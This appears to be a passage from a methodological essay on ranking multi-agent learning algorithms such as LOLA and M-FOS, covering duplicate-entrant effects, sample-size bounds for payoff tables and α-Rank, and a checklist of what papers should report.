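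In the prisoner's dilemma results of Lu and colleagues, LOLA's uniform score is slightly higher than M-MAML's when M-FOS is excluded (−1.14 versus −1.19) but slightly lower when M-FOS is included (−1.38 versus −1.36).

Giving each column a quarter of the weight is arbitrary. LOLA would stay ahead if M-FOS made up less than about 17% of the opponents and the other three split the rest equally. It would also stay ahead, at −1.11 to −1.27, if M-FOS had trained only with PPO.

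Entering a learner more than once has a similar effect. Suppose an experimenter includes LOLA at three nearly identical learning rates, and each version gets the same payoffs. LOLA does better than M-MAML against LOLA, so the extra columns raise LOLA's score back above M-MAML's (−1.28 versus −1.29). A researcher who tests several variants of a new method can improve its rank this way without meaning to, if the variants do well with each other.

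NE-regret looks safer because exact copies don't change what players can earn at an equilibrium, but copies can affect which equilibrium the highest-entropy rule picks. Suppose a table has two symmetric equilibria, one in which everyone chooses A and another in which players choose B 90% of the time and C 10% of the time. The first has an entropy of 0 and the second has 0.33, so the rule picks the second. If A appears twice, players can split equally between the copies, which raises the first equilibrium's entropy to 0.69, and the rule picks A.

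One remedy is to recompute and publish the ranking with each learner removed in turn. Another is to group variants of the same method and give each group an equal share of the weight, though the experimenter still has to decide what counts as a variant.

### How many matches are enough?

Even with the settings and entrants fixed, simulation gives only an estimate of each payoff. Tuyls and colleagues show that if the largest error in any entry is ε, a player at an equilibrium of the estimated table can gain at most 2ε in true payoff by switching to another learner. Switching gains nothing according to the estimates, but the true payoff from switching could be higher by ε and the true payoff from staying could be lower by ε.

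They then calculate how many matches keep the error below ε. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the table contains K separately estimated payoffs, a probability of at least 1 − δ requires

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K))) / (2ε²)

matches for each entry. (The general formula in the paper leaves out the first 2, but its worked example includes it.)

Published tables can fall far short of this. In a comparison of three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, each pair played between 63 and 133 games. The formula gives 78% confidence that the errors are below 0.15, so a player at the estimated equilibrium might raise its chance of winning by 30 percentage points by switching strategies. For a simplified poker game with payoffs from −13 to 13, Tuyls and colleagues had 100 samples per entry but would have needed 886,000 for 95% confidence in an error below 0.05.

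The prisoner's dilemma table has 16 entries between −3 and 0. The same standard requires about 11,600 matches per entry, and Lu and colleagues ran 40,960. Chicken, where payoffs go down to −100, would require about 13 million. The formula uses only the range of possible payoffs, so it overestimates the number of matches needed when most results lie close together, but a small sample is likely to miss a rare crash.

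The 40,960 M-FOS matches came from ten runs, and matches that use the same trained meta-policy aren't independent evidence about the training method. The formula should therefore use n = 10 rather than n = 40,960, and with so few samples it gives no useful guarantee.

In the rerun by Cooijmans and colleagues, the naive learner's average of −2.02 against M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma has a standard error of 0.06 across 30 models, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.33 between training runs. If the original ten runs varied as much, their average would have a standard error of about 0.10, and chance could easily explain the gap between −2.14 and −2.02.

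The averages can also hide what happens in individual runs. Two M-FOS agents average −0.01 in chicken, with a standard error of 0.13, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 between models. In many of the runs, one agent probably drove straight most of the time while the other gave way, though the average alone would suggest that both swerved.

For α-Rank, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes the order of two payoffs. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, proved that, with infinitely strong selection, the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if every profile has more than

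8 M² ln(2|S|K/δ) / Δ²

matches. Here payoffs lie between −M and M, |S| is the number of profiles, K is now the number of players, and Δ is the smallest difference between two payoffs that the method has to compare. Halving that difference quadruples the number of matches.

In the prisoner's dilemma table, the smallest difference is 0.05, so 95% confidence would take about 51,500 matches per profile. In chicken, the smallest difference is 0.03, and the same confidence would take more than 160 million matches per profile. These figures assume that the estimated differences are the true ones, which an experimenter can't know in advance.

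Rowland and colleagues therefore propose choosing matches as the results come in. Their algorithm keeps a confidence interval around each payoff and stops comparing two payoffs once their intervals no longer overlap. The remaining matches go to comparisons still undecided. This would suit tables of learners, because each sample is a whole learning run.

The method can still run out of matches. Ten soccer-playing agents required 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the algorithm reached their limit of 100,000 matches. Some of these versions made more mistakes when they were required to be more certain, because they used nearly all their matches on a few close comparisons and left too few for the rest. If two payoffs are exactly equal, the algorithm may never stop.

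When uncertainty remains, Rowland and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest α-Rank scores each profile could have given the intervals around the payoffs. For the chicken table, this would show that the close result between the naive learner and M-MAML when each plays M-FOS changes no two-population score by more than about three percentage points.

All these calculations deal only with noise. Running more matches would have made the estimates of −85.96 and −1.64 more precise without bringing them closer together.

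### What to report

Most of the problems above would have been easier to find if the papers had given more detail. Anyone publishing a table of learners should state:

- The exact update formula for each learner and its step sizes, including the opponent's step size that LOLA assumes, and whether returns are discounted sums or per-round averages. A learning rate of 1 means something 25 times larger with one than with the other.
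- How each learner gets its starting policy.
- The number of updates, and whether each entry is an average over the match or a final return. A plot of both payoffs after every update would let readers calculate either.
- Both players' payoffs in every pairing, separately for each role if the game isn't symmetric.
- What training took place before the match, against which opponents, in which role and at what cost. A method that trains for each opponent should also have a held-out score, or a row clearly marked as a set of best replies.
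- The number of independent training runs as well as the number of matches, with standard errors calculated across the runs.
- The results of every optimiser the experimenter tried, along with the rule for choosing among them.
- How the ranking changes when each learner is removed, and which comparisons are too close to call.

Publishing the payoffs from every run would cover several of these. It would also let other researchers repeat Li and Wellman's resampling of random seeds, or apply a ranking method that the original experimenters hadn't considered.
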